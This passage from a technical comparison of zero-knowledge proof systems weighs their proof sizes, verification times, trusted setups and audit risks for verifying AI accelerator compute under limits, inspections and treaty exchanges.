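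Setup and ease of audit therefore deserve more weight than proof size. Maturity does too, though years of use don't guarantee correct code. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* describes a flaw in the software behind a cryptocurrency worth about $60 million. The verifier used some values supplied by the prover without checking them, so a dishonest prover could get false statements accepted even if the trusted setup ceremony had been perfect. A simple range proof at least needs less code, which leaves less room for such a mistake, and has more independent implementations to compare it with.

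### Where size or speed becomes a constraint

When a proof is published on a blockchain, both its size and its verification time add to the fee. Zhou and Chau's VeRange keeps that fee low, as does Groth16, which takes three pairings to verify. For a large claim, a developer can also keep the fee low by proving in Groth16 that a STARK is valid and publishing only the short Groth16 proof. That proof needs a trusted setup and lacks the STARK's resistance to quantum computers.

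Size can also matter because a data centre that guards valuable model weights might let inspectors take out only what fits on a printed sheet. A QR code holds up to 2,953 bytes, enough for a Bulletproof on d or the aggregate proof for all 4,096 counters. The 69-kilobyte STARK would need 24 codes.

Proof sizes and checking times add up when accelerators report often. If every accelerator in the example proved its compute once a minute, the fleet would produce about 354 million proofs in 60 days. Separate 64-bit Bulletproofs would take up 238 gigabytes, and one core would need a little over seven days to check them. STARKs, at 69 kilobytes each, would take up 24 terabytes. Groth16 proofs would take up only 45 gigabytes, but one core would need 33 days to check them at 8 milliseconds each.

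The number of verifiers also affects how much data must be sent. In Ramanan and colleagues' protocol, every participant checks everyone else's proof. With 100 participants, one round requires sending 9.1 megabytes across the network using Bulletproofs and 186 megabytes using STARKs. Treaty members could exchange either amount every quarter, but the difference would be significant if they exchanged proofs every minute.

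Some uses need an immediate answer, such as a licensing server that might check whether a developer has enough compute left under the limit before each new job starts. Gopalakrishna allows 10 to 50 milliseconds for a proof inside an automated tool call. A 64-bit Bulletproof takes about 13 milliseconds to make and check, which is within that range. The Halo2 and STARK proofs that Ramanan and colleagues measured took 74 to 89 milliseconds, which would be too slow unless the developer prepared them in advance.
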